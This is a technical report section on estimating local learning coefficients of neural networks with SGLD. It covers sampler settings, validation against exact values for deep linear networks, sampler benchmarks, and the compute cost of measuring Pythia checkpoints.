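Real networks show a similar dependence. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that, for one fixed trained model, the estimate had a log-linear relationship with $\gamma$ at each of several step sizes. The soft count gives this kind of relationship when a network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold change in $\gamma$ then moves the threshold past the same number of directions. In that case, no value of $\gamma$ is a natural choice.

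### Step size

If the step size is too small, the chain hardly moves, so the trace stays near the baseline and the estimate is close to zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes this as freezing. If the step size is too large, the chain overshoots in steep directions. The trace then settles too high, which inflates the estimate, and at even larger step sizes it diverges.

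Both errors can occur in the same chain. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues ($\epsilon=5\times10^{-5}$, $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=0.01$), a converged chain with infinitely small steps would return 1.50 for the four-direction valley. In a chain of 4,000 steps with the first 2,500 discarded, the steepest direction would contribute 0.80 instead of 0.50 because the steps overshoot. The direction of curvature 0.1 would contribute 0.19 instead of 0.50 because the chain would not have time to spread along it. The total would be about 1.49, which is close to the true value only because the two errors nearly cancel.

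Furman and Lau used different settings for deep linear networks of different sizes, but some runs still failed because their chains "blew up". They monitored stability with the acceptance rate from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes a Langevin step and then accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects for the error from the finite step size. SGLD accepts every step, but the acceptance probability can still serve as a diagnostic, and low values suggest that the step is too large. In some of their runs, the average rate was low enough to suggest instability.

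Preconditioning makes the step size easier to choose. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments on deep linear networks, SGLD with RMSProp or Adam step-size scaling gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did.

### Number and length of chains, and burn-in

A single chain can settle into an unrepresentative part of the valley without any sign in its trace. Running several chains reveals the problem if their traces level off at different heights, and averaging the chains' estimates reduces random error. Four to eight chains are typical. Beyond that, extra chains take more computation and don't correct errors that all chains share, such as those caused by too large a step size.

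A chain that is too short ends while the trace is still rising, which usually makes the estimate too low. A longer chain is better in principle, but with weak localization it has more time to drift away from the checkpoint. The chains of Carroll and colleagues are too short to spread far in flat directions. The noise produces a standard deviation of only about 0.45 in 4,000 steps, although $\gamma=0.01$ would allow a standard deviation of 10.

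Too little burn-in lowers the estimate, and too much discards good draws. The discarded share varies widely. Lau and colleagues discarded 90%, Carroll and colleagues discarded 62.5% of each chain, and *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* discards 30% of 100,000 steps.

Carroll and colleagues first chose the burn-in by eye from the traces and then checked it with statistics. The Geweke diagnostic takes the difference between the average of the first 10% of the retained draws and that of the last 50%, and divides it by the expected random error. Values between −2 and 2 normally indicate a suitable burn-in, but most of their chains fell well outside this range. They judged the test too sensitive to tiny trends and instead expressed the difference as a percentage of the overall average. This percentage was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2%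 for 22. The exceptions matched the traces that looked unsettled, including some from the end of training. Whether drifts of this size matter depends on the size of the changes along the LLC curve.

### Minibatch size and evaluation data

If the minibatches are too small, the trace becomes more ragged and settles too high. Very large minibatches avoid this at a greater cost per step. In a given direction, the ratio of the minibatch noise variance to the deliberate noise variance is

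$$\frac{\epsilon\,(n\beta)^2 s^2}{4m},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the gradient between individual examples. For the deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues, with $\epsilon=2\times10^{-8}$, $n\beta=72{,}400$ and $m=500$, this is about $0.05\,s^2$. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues it is about $0.00001\,s^2$, nearly 5,000 times smaller for the same $s^2$. This is a strong practical argument for a low $n\beta$, because it allows minibatches that fit in memory.

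The LLC depends on the data used to compute the loss, so the choice of text matters. Urdshals and colleagues sampled their Pythia models on the Pile, with minibatches of 32 sequences and the full context of 2,048 tokens. They computed the baseline on eight minibatches, or 524,288 tokens. With too little baseline text, the traces may start visibly above or below the baseline. Using the same text at every checkpoint makes part of the baseline error common to all of them, and this shared error shifts the curve up or down more than it changes its shape.

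### Calibration sweeps

Theory does not determine the sampler's settings, so researchers try a grid of values and look for a region where the estimate changes little. Carroll and colleagues varied the step size and $n\beta$ on a few training runs and checkpoints, using trial chains with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws.

For each value of $n\beta$, Carroll and colleagues plotted the estimate against the step size. At very small steps, the estimate grows with the step size because the chain has not finished climbing. The curve then bends into a flatter stretch. They looked for this bend, which they call the "elbow", a term from a 2024 master's thesis by A. K. Xu. At still larger steps, the chains diverge. Among the settings in the flat stretch, they preferred the largest $n\beta$, to come as close as possible to $n/\log n$, and then the largest step size, so that the chains could be shorter.

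Along a flat stretch, the step size has little effect on the estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong, as the four-direction valley illustrates. With $n\beta=30$ and chains of the same length as in this sweep, raising the step size from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ changes the estimate from 0.71 to 0.79 (about 11%) when $\gamma=300$, and from 0.80 to 1.02 (about 26%) when $\gamma=3$. Stronger localization gives a flatter curve and an estimate further from 1.5, because a strong pull shortens the time the chain needs to settle in shallow directions but also keeps those directions from contributing to the estimate.

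*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) sets out a more formal procedure. For each task, it tests five step sizes against five values of $\gamma$, with $n\beta=m/\log m$. Each estimate uses four chains of 1,100 steps: 100 for burn-in, then 100 draws at intervals of ten steps. The procedure accepts a pair of settings only if the chains pass two tests:

- The Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, must be at most 1.10. A value of 1 indicates agreement.
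- The effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information as the correlated ones, must be at least 25 per chain.

Among the accepted pairs, the procedure selects the one whose estimates vary least relative to their mean. It then uses a run about nine times as long to check that the estimate has stopped changing. If a calibration fails these tests, the paper does not base claims on it. The tests provide a much better record of convergence than a visual check. However, like the search for an elbow, they can favor a $\gamma$ that hides shallow directions, because strong localization helps chains agree and settle quickly.

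Calibrating the sampler on a model whose LLC is known avoids this problem. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which uses SGLD to estimate how individual training examples affect a model, describes a sweep of this kind on a deep linear network. The settings that recovered the true LLC determined the range for a later sweep of the influence estimates. That range was still wide, with step sizes from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$ and values of $\gamma$ from 0.01 to one million. The true LLC of a transformer is unknown, and settings that work on a linear network may not suit a language model with a very different spread of curvatures.

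### Which patterns in the data the estimate can register

The soft count describes the effect of $n\beta$ in terms of curvature, while *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) describes it in terms of patterns in the training data.

Chen and Murfet arrange the probabilities of every continuation $y$ after every context $x$ in a large matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, which they call modes, each with a strength called its singular value. In text from the Pile, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the next word "to", and another predicts closing brackets. In the simplest kind of mode, $x$ is always followed by $y$, and $y$ never follows anything else. The strength of such a mode is the square root of the probability of $x$, so it is 0.01 if $x$ makes up one in 10,000 contexts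 and 0.001 if $x$ makes up one in a million.

Dropping all modes below some cutoff gives a simplified data distribution. The theorem of Chen and Murfet compares an LLC estimate on the real data with one on the simplified data, using the same random noise in both chains. Suppose that, everywhere the chains go, the simplification changes the gradient of the expected loss by less than $A$ and the loss itself by less than $B$. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than approximately

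$$\frac{n\beta\,Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta B.$$

Here $Q$ bounds the size of the loss's gradient, and $M$ bounds how quickly that gradient changes from place to place.

Both terms grow with $n\beta$. To keep the two estimates equally close at a higher $n\beta$, $A$ and $B$ must be smaller, so the simplified data must include weaker modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature as a dial for resolution. At a low $n\beta$, the estimate reflects only the dominant patterns, and as $n\beta$ rises it also reflects rarer ones, such as uncommon word pairs.

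The theorem's upper bound can show that weak modes make little difference at a low $n\beta$, but not that they enter the estimate when $n\beta$ rises, because the actual difference may stay far below the bound. Chen and Murfet acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied the effect of varying $\beta$ in transformers, except to choose a setting.

The theorem also requires $n\beta M<\gamma$, which is demanding. In a quadratic valley, $M$ is at least the largest curvature, so every direction would contribute less than one quarter to the soft count. The theorem thus applies where the localization pulls more strongly than the data in every direction and the estimate is far from a count of constrained directions. For experiments on Pythia-6.9B with $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=300$, $M$ must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a largest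 curvature of about 150 for an image classifier with only 270,000 parameters. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise the limit to 120. They acknowledge that the condition would be unrealistic if the curvature of large transformers were orders of magnitude higher.

If this picture is right, it may help explain why estimates from unfinished checkpoints are sensible at all. Such a checkpoint is probably not a minimum of the full loss, but it could be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the model has already learned. Chen and Murfet consider this more reasonable than the usual assumption but do not claim to have settled the question.

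### Published settings and what they allow one to compare

The settings in published work differ by orders of magnitude. The attention-head row refers to the refined LLCs of Wang and colleagues.

| Work | Network | Inverse temperature and localization | Step size | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Two-layer transformers, 2.65 million parameters | nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 of 4,000 steps |
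| Wang and colleagues | Attention heads in a small transformer | γ = 200 | 10⁻³ | 4 of 200 draws |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million parameters | nβ = 30, γ = 300 | 10⁻³ | 4 of 200 steps |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | nβ = 30, γ = 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 of 100 steps |
| Chen and Murfet | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | nβ = 10, γ = 300 | 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ | 100 steps each |

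Converged chains in the four-direction valley would give an estimate of 1.50 with the $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ used by Carroll and colleagues, 0.75 with those used by Urdshals and colleagues, and 0.61 with those used by Chen and Murfet. The last two pairs of settings come from work on the same Pythia model.

Within the Pythia family, Urdshals and colleagues kept $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ fixed but had to reduce the step size as the models grew. It was $10^{-3}$ at 14 million parameters, $10^{-4}$ at 160 and 410 million, $3\times10^{-5}$ at 1 and 1.4 billion, and $3\times10^{-6}$ at 6.9 billion. They also used half as many steps for models with 1 billion parameters or more. The step size multiplied by the number of steps falls from 0.2 for the smallest model to 0.0003 for the largest. This product doesn't directly give the distance a chain travels, because their sampler is preconditioned and its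 actual steps also depend on the size of the gradients. Still, there is no reason to assume that the chains are equally close to convergence at every model size.

Estimates for models of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. A higher value for one model may reflect a more tightly constrained solution, a different spread of curvatures around the threshold or a chain that got further in its allotted steps. Urdshals and colleagues consider it a problem that their own estimates are in the hundreds for models with anywhere from millions to billions of parameters. They could not obtain stable estimates at $1/\log n$, which they call the only principled inverse temperature, so they used a different one. They say the resulting estimates are at best meaningful "up to whatever effect this variation has on estimates". They therefore focus on comparing checkpoints of a single model at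 the same settings, hypothesizing that the effect of temperature does not distort those comparisons. Carroll and colleagues likewise used one compromise setting for all their runs, although it left some checkpoints insufficiently converged.

Fixed settings remove one source of variation from the curve, but the hypothesis could still fail. Suppose that training triples every curvature of the four-direction valley and changes nothing else. The true coefficient stays at 1.5, but the soft count at $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$ rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Changes in the scale of the weights can have a similar effect, because $\gamma$ penalizes distance in the raw parameters. A smooth rise in $\hat\lambda$ during training could therefore come from gradual sharpening, with no new constrained directions. In the soft count, tripling every curvature is equivalent to cutting $\gamma$ to a third, so measuring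 the same checkpoints at a second value of $\gamma$ would show how much sharpening would produce the observed rise.

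## Testing the estimator where the true value is known

The most direct way to test the sampler and its settings is to run it on a network whose LLC is known exactly. Such networks are rare because the general method for finding the LLC, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, requires coordinates in which the excess loss becomes a product of powers, and nobody can find these for a realistic nonlinear network. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) lists model classes with exact values or bounds, including restricted Boltzmann machines, normal mixtures and networks with one hidden layer. Deep linear networks are closer to modern practice because they can have dozens of large layers, and Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their LLC in 2024.

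### Aoyagi's formula

A deep linear network multiplies its input by $M$ weight matrices, $y = W_M\cdots W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss landscape over the separate factors is much more complicated. One can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two adjacent layers without changing the product, and if the product has less than full rank, there are further ways to change the factors while preserving it.

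Let $H_0,\dots,H_M$ be the layer widths, starting with the input, and let $r$ be the rank of the true product. Each layer has a spare width $\Delta_j = H_j - r$. The formula uses a set $\Sigma$ of the $\ell+1$ layers with the least spare width. If $S$ is their total spare width, $\Sigma$ must satisfy

$$\max_{\Sigma}\Delta < \min_{\text{outside }\Sigma}\Delta, \qquad \ell\max_{\Sigma}\Delta \le S < \ell\min_{\text{outside }\Sigma}\Delta.$$

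With $a = S - \ell(\lceil S/\ell\rceil - 1)$, the learning coefficient is

$$\lambda = \frac{r(H_0+H_M)-r^2}{2} + \frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell} - \frac{\ell-1}{4\ell}S^2 + \frac12\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in\Sigma}}\Delta_i\Delta_j.$$

The first term is half the number of independent directions in which a rank-$r$ matrix can change while keeping its rank. The other terms come from the spare width.

For two square matrices of width $H$, the formula reduces to $H^2/2-(H-r)^2/8$, plus $1/8$ if $H-r$ is odd. With $H=1$ and $r=0$, the loss is $a^2b^2$ and the formula gives $1/2$, as before. With $H=100$, the network has 20,000 parameters, and its coefficient is 5,000 at full rank, 4,687.5 at rank 50 and 3,750 at rank 0. A regular model of the same size would have a coefficient of 10,000.

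### Experiments up to 100 million parameters

Furman and Lau first ran the comparison, and Lau and colleagues describe it more fully. For each target size they drew the number of layers and the widths at random, filled the matrices with random weights, and reduced each matrix to a random rank with probability one half. They drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network's own outputs as labels, so the chosen weights were an exact minimum. All runs used minibatches of 500, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=1/\log n$.

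| Target size (parameters) | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | Examples | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 93 |
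| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values at every size. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors for each size but do not report averages. They also trained networks with 50,000 steps of SGD and estimated the coefficient at the minimum that training found, as is usual in practice. The estimates were still accurate, even though this procedure uses the same data for training and sampling.

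The last row has 54 networks because the compute budget was limited and some chains diverged, and Lau and colleagues do not say how much each contributed. If many chains failed, the plots leave out the networks that were hardest to sample. The test was also not blind. Furman and Lau say that having theoretical values to compare against gave them strong feedback on their procedures, which nobody has when choosing settings for a language model.

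Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all global minima, but the sampler starts at one particular minimum. The difference can be large, although Lau and colleagues expect it to be small and say they do not know this. In the two-layer network of width 100 with $W_1=0$ and $W_2$ invertible, the product is zero nearby only if all 10,000 entries of $W_1$ are zero, so the LLC is 5,000, while the formula gives 3,750. A perfect estimator would appear to be a third too high. If $W_1$ has rank 50 instead, the LLC is still 5,000 and the discrepancy is about 7%. The random rank reductions can produce points like these, so some of the apparent error may come from the reference value.

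### One step size for a whole batch of networks

Furman and Lau tuned the step size once for each row of the table. Networks of similar size can have very different curvatures, however, and the average Metropolis acceptance probability varied widely within a row, with a tail of low values. To compute it, they took a step from $x$ to $x'$ and evaluated

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

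where $\pi$ is the density being sampled and $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability density of proposing $x'$ from $x$. With infinitely small steps the ratio would be 1. They recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95, calculated on about one step in twenty to save time. Their instructions for correcting the step size are the wrong way round: they advise a larger step when the probability is too low, although by their own explanation a low probability means that the step is already too large.

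The acceptance probability is a warning sign and does not measure the error in $\hat\lambda$. For a quadratic loss with $D$ equally steep directions, full gradients and small steps, the log of the ratio has a variance of about $D(\epsilon k)^3/16$, where $k=n\beta\mu+\gamma$ as before. The relative bias in the estimate is about $\epsilon k/4$ for any $D$. An average acceptance probability of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a bias of about 2.8% with a thousand such directions and 0.28% with a million, so a target that suits a small network may require needlessly small steps in a large one.

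### Estimates during training

Furman and Lau also followed deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs through training. When its weights start very small, such a network learns the components of its target one at a time, so its loss falls in steps as its effective rank rises from 0 to 5. At each point, they replaced the training labels with the network's current outputs, which made that point an exact minimum. The estimate rose whenever the loss dropped.

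Of the linear experiments, this is the closest to how LLC curves are used in language models, and it supports the claim that the estimate reflects new structure. But the exact LLC does not change at these steps. As long as the hidden layers have at least five units and no matrix is exactly rank-deficient, small weight changes can move all 25 entries of the product independently, so $\lambda=25/2=12.5$ throughout training. Early on, most of those 25 directions have curvatures too small for the sampler to detect. If it detected only the directions that belong to the $r$ components learned so far, the soft count would be $r(10-r)/2$, which takes the values 0, 4.5, 8, 10.5, 12 and 12.5 as $r$ goes from 0 to 5.

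The steps in the curve thus come from measuring at a finite tolerance. This finite-tolerance quantity may well be more useful for following a network's development, but a jump in $\hat\lambda$ does not necessarily mean a jump in $\lambda$. These chains also had only 100 steps each, so they had little time to spread along shallow directions.

### Minibatches and rescaling in small ReLU networks

For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could check the stochastic sampler, SGLD, only against a more exact one, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) with gradients from the full dataset. They compared the two on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, using between 100 and 100,000 examples. Both samplers started from the same true parameters and used a step size of $10^{-5}$.

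The SGLD and MALA estimates agreed closely at every dataset size. SGLD ran much faster, and its advantage grew with the dataset, as expected, because MALA computes each gradient from all 100,000 examples, while SGLD uses only 32.

The agreement is some evidence that using minibatches does little harm, but it is weaker evidence for language models. The labels in this test were the true network's outputs without any noise, so every example's gradient is zero at the true parameters, and gradients near them differ little between minibatches. In text, the next token is uncertain even for a perfect model, so the gradients of individual examples do not vanish at a minimum. The comparison also cannot reveal errors that both samplers share, such as those caused by too little time to explore shallow directions.

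In their other check, Furman and Lau rescaled the parameters of ReLU networks in a way that changes neither the network's function nor its true LLC. They divided one layer's weights and biases by a factor $\alpha$ and multiplied the next layer's weights by $\alpha$. The estimate stayed constant, up to statistical error, over eight orders of magnitude in $\alpha$.

But they set the step sizes for each layer by hand, using the known value of $\alpha$. With perfectly matched step sizes, the chain in the rescaled network is the original chain in new units, except for the pull toward the checkpoint, so much of the result was assured in advance. That pull comes from the localization term, which is not invariant to rescaling. In the soft count, a direction with $n\beta\mu=100\gamma$ contributes 0.495. If rescaling makes its weight ten times larger, its curvature falls by a factor of 100 and its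 contribution falls to 0.25. RMSProp scaling does not remove the problem, because it changes how the chain moves but not $\gamma$. It also adjusts the step size only partway: a weight multiplied by $c$ has a gradient $c$ times smaller, so RMSProp makes its step size $c$ times larger, whereas full compensation would require a factor of $c^2$. Lau and colleagues say they tested invariance only in one easy case.

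### A benchmark of five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the deep linear test into a benchmark. They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- SGLD with RMSProp step sizes, the preconditioned version described earlier;
- an Adam-like version, which also replaces the current gradient with a running average;
- stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which gives the chain momentum and slows it with friction;
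- the stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT), which adjusts that friction as it runs.

They generated 100 problems at each of four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and ran every sampler at a range of step sizes. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=1/\log n$, where $n$ was one million examples. Unlike in the earlier experiments, they added random noise with a variance of 1/4 to each output, so the gradients of individual examples no longer vanished at the true parameters. This makes the benchmark a better test of minibatch sampling.

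The main measure was the relative error $(\hat\lambda-\lambda)/\lambda$, averaged over the problems. Hitchcock and Hoogland also recorded its standard deviation, the share of runs that failed numerically, and the share of network pairs that the estimates ordered correctly.

Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size. This is weak evidence of accuracy by itself, because the bias changes sign between very small and very large steps, so the average error is likely to cross zero somewhere in between. In a language model, where the true value is unknown, nobody could tell which step size that was. For plain SGLD, the average error crossed zero at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. The RMSProp and Adam versions were less sensitive to the step size and combined a small average error with less variation between networks. Their advantage was clear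 from one million parameters upward and less clear at 100,000.

These two versions also ordered the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, including steps too small to give accurate values. That is encouraging for comparisons between checkpoints, where the order matters more than the level. However, the benchmark's ordering task is often easy. In the largest class, widths run from 500 to 3,000, and a full-rank, two-layer square network would have a coefficient of 125,000 at the smallest width and 4.5 million at the largest. The coefficients of successive language model checkpoints may differ by only a few percent.

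Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred RMSProp to Adam because RMSProp's failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, its loss traces spike and its estimates rise to orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the theoretical maximum for $d$ parameters. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, and its traces can look normal when the step is too large, so a wrong estimate could be mistaken for a correct one when the true value is unknown.

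### From linear networks to language models

Parameter count is probably not the main obstacle to applying these results to language models. The estimator worked on models with a thousand to 100 million parameters after Furman and Lau retuned its step size, and the theory gives no reason to expect a limit at a billion. The differences in structure, data and settings between the test models and language models are more worrying.

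A deep linear network has no nonlinearities and no attention, but some of its degeneracies also occur in transformers. In an attention head, for example, the value and output matrices multiply each other with no nonlinearity between them, and Hitchcock and Hoogland note that ReLU neurons that are always active behave like a linear network. Normalization layers and neurons that never activate cause other kinds of degeneracy, and they acknowledge that their benchmark may not represent all the kinds that arise in practice.

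The data in the linear experiments are also much simpler than text. The inputs are independent numbers with equal variance, while text has a few very common patterns and many rare ones, which probably gives the loss a much wider spread of curvatures. The network can represent the true function exactly, which guarantees the regularity condition that is in doubt for real data. The linear tests also avoid the problem of unfinished checkpoints by starting at a minimum or changing the labels to create one.

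Even if language models behaved like deep linear networks, the published tests would not cover the settings that researchers use on them. The linear benchmark used $n\beta\approx72{,}400$ and $\gamma=1$, which put the threshold of the soft count at a curvature of about 0.000014. The Pythia settings of Urdshals and colleagues, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, put it at 10. Their chains had 100 or 200 steps, compared with 50,000 in the benchmark. Accuracy at the benchmark settings is weak evidence of accuracy at the Pythia settings, where the estimator leaves out any direction whose curvature is well below 10. Running the linear benchmark at the Pythia settings would need no new mathematics, and would show how much of the true value the estimator recovers and whether it at least ranks networks in the right order.

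The direct evidence from transformers is about whether estimates are consistent. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3.3 million parameters ten times from different random starts, and the final estimates were very similar. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of one attention head in a four-layer model over training, at step sizes from $10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-3}$. RMSProp gave more consistent curves than plain SGLD and fewer spikes in the loss. These results make random sampling error a less likely explanation for the shape of a curve, but neither check would reveal a bias common to every run.

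Success on linear networks with 100 million parameters makes it unlikely that the method fails merely because a landscape is high-dimensional and singular. It does not justify reading an estimate for a billion-parameter transformer as its true LLC, and it supports comparisons between checkpoints only indirectly. Furman and Lau limit their claim to linear networks and say that testing accuracy on nonlinear ones will require substantial new mathematics.

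Some of that mathematics now exists for models with two parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* provides an algorithm for any loss that is a polynomial in two parameters with rational coefficients, and applies it to polynomial networks of increasing depth that reuse the same weights. It proposes using these exact values to calibrate samplers, and notes that earlier estimates for parts of transformers had no exact values to compare with. Studying a two-dimensional slice of a large model's parameter space could conceivably connect this work to transformers, but the algorithm does not apply to them directly because a transformer's loss is not a polynomial. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a benchmark with an exact answer for a transformer. Urdshals and colleagues instead compare their Pythia estimates with how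 far the models can be compressed before their loss rises.

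## What an estimate costs and how large the models have been

Urdshals and colleagues report that a single LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200, an Nvidia GPU with 141 GB of memory. They don't break this time down, but a rough breakdown can be calculated from their sampler settings. That breakdown, and the projections from it to other models and longer chains, are this report's calculations, not published measurements.

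### Computation for one estimate

Four chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, process

$$4\times100\times32\times2{,}048\approx 26.2\text{ million tokens}.$$

Computing losses and gradients for $D$ tokens in a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6ND$ floating-point operations, by a standard rule. The forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. With $N=6.9$ billion, the total is about $1.1\times10^{18}$ operations. Computing the baseline loss adds less than 1%, because it requires only forward passes on eight minibatches.

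Over 3.5 hours, this comes to about 86 trillion operations per second, with each sampling step taking about 32 seconds. Nvidia rates the H200 at roughly 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit matrix multiplication, so better-optimized code could probably make the run several times faster.

Training also takes $6N$ operations per token, so an estimate's share of the training computation depends only on the two token counts. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so one estimate takes about 0.009% of the training computation. With the same settings and training data, this share would be the same at any model size.

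### Memory, and what changes at 70 billion parameters

Preconditioned SGLD stores four numbers for every parameter: its current value, its value at the checkpoint, its gradient and the running average of its squared gradient. Urdshals and colleagues do not state their numerical precision, but if all four numbers are stored in 32-bit precision, a model with 6.9 billion parameters needs 27.6 GB for each, or about 110 GB in total.

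That leaves about 30 GB of the H200's memory for everything else. The model's output scores for one full minibatch would take about 13 GB, and their gradients about another 13 GB. A single GPU would therefore probably have to process the minibatch in parts and add up the gradients, which does not change the estimate.

Storing everything in 16-bit precision would halve the 110 GB, but bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training, keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding the parameters after every step would add an error that the sampler's temperature does not account for, and this error matters more as the step size shrinks.

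At 70 billion parameters, the four 32-bit sets take up 1,120 GB. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves only 8 GB for the forward and backward passes, so the job would need more GPUs or lower precision. The computation grows about tenfold, to 36 GPU-hours per estimate at the same speed per GPU.

Even this figure is right only if 100 steps per chain would still be enough. Furman and Lau found that larger networks tend to need smaller steps, and therefore more of them. They suggest that μ-parameterization, a way of scaling a network so that settings tuned on a small version carry over to a large one, might reduce the retuning, but they leave this to future work. In the Pythia experiments, the step size fell tenfold between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters while the number of steps stayed at 100. Taking ten times as many steps to compensate would have increased the compute for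 the 6.9-billion-parameter estimate from 3.5 to 35 GPU-hours.

### The cost of a curve

One estimate at each of Pythia-6.9B's 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, or 22 days on one H200. That is about 1.3% of the computation used to train the model, and it covers only the final measurements. A developer could easily afford this, but it is a substantial expense for an outside research group.

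Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the same sampler for a different purpose and warn that calibration sweeps can dominate the total time. The projected costs for Pythia-6.9B show how this could happen:

| Task | Sampling steps | H200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 400 | 3.5 |
| All 154 checkpoints | 61,600 | 539 |
| All 154 checkpoints, three random seeds | 184,800 | 1,617 |
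| Grid of 25 settings at one checkpoint, chains of 100 steps | 10,000 | 88 |
| The same grid, chains of 1,100 steps | 110,000 | 963 |
| One chain of 50,000 steps | 50,000 | 438 |

The grid with 1,100-step chains follows the calibration procedure in *Dead-Direction Signatures*. Running it at one checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B would take more compute than measuring the whole curve once. The last row uses the chain length from the deep linear benchmark. The Pythia estimates used short chains to limit compute.

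### Cheaper measurements

Compute is proportional to the total number of steps, so halving the length of every chain halves the compute, but the chains would then miss even more of the shallow directions. Running two chains instead of four saves the same amount without shortening the chains, but makes it harder to notice when one has strayed.

Another option is to process fewer tokens at each step. A minibatch of 8 sequences takes a quarter of the compute of one of 32 but quadruples the variance of the gradient noise. Shortening the sequences also saves compute, but it changes the loss itself. With a context of 512 tokens, a mechanism that retrieves information from 1,000 tokens back would have no effect on the estimate.

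Measuring 20 checkpoints instead of 154 would cut the compute for the curve to 70 GPU-hours. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so this would mean measuring about every eighth one. A sudden jump and a steady rise over the same 8,000 steps could then give the same two points, which weakens the evidence on whether training has distinct stages. A sensible compromise would be to measure a coarse curve first, then add checkpoints wherever it changes quickly, although this could still miss a short plateau inside a gentle rise.

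Sampling a single component mainly saves memory, because only that component needs the extra sets of numbers while the rest of the model stays fixed. Computation falls less, because every step still requires a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass from the output to the component. Skipping the weight gradients for everything else saves between one third and two thirds of the $6ND$ operations, depending on the component's depth in the network.

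These savings disappear if the study covers every component. Ji and colleagues examine all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, or 22,176 combinations. Sampling each one with the token count of Urdshals and colleagues would take 10 to 20 minutes, or roughly 3,700 to 7,400 GPU-hours in total. Ji and colleagues instead compute the Fisher information's curvatures for each component on a bracket-matching task. One set of curvatures gives the quadratic part of the estimate at every inverse temperature without sampling. This method omits higher-order terms, and the components' values still do not add up to the network's LLC.

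### Other quantities from the same samples

Some of the largest models sampled with SGLD were sampled for purposes other than estimating the LLC. The LLC estimate uses the average loss over the draws, while two related quantities, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, use covariances, which measure how two losses vary together across draws.

A susceptibility measures how some property of the model would respond to a small change in the training data. Let $\phi(w)$ be that property, such as the loss on a benchmark, and let $\ell_z(w)$ be the loss on one training example $z$. Moving a small fraction $h$ of the data's weight onto $z$ changes the average loss $L$ by $h(\ell_z-L)$. In the tempered posterior, this multiplies the density at each $w$ by $e^{-n\beta h(\ell_z(w)-L(w))}$, apart from normalization. To first order in $h$, the average of $\phi$ then changes by $-n\beta h$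 times a covariance, and dividing by $n\beta h$ gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_z-L\right].$$

If the draws with an unusually high loss on $z$ also tend to have a high benchmark loss, the susceptibility is negative, and giving $z$ more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

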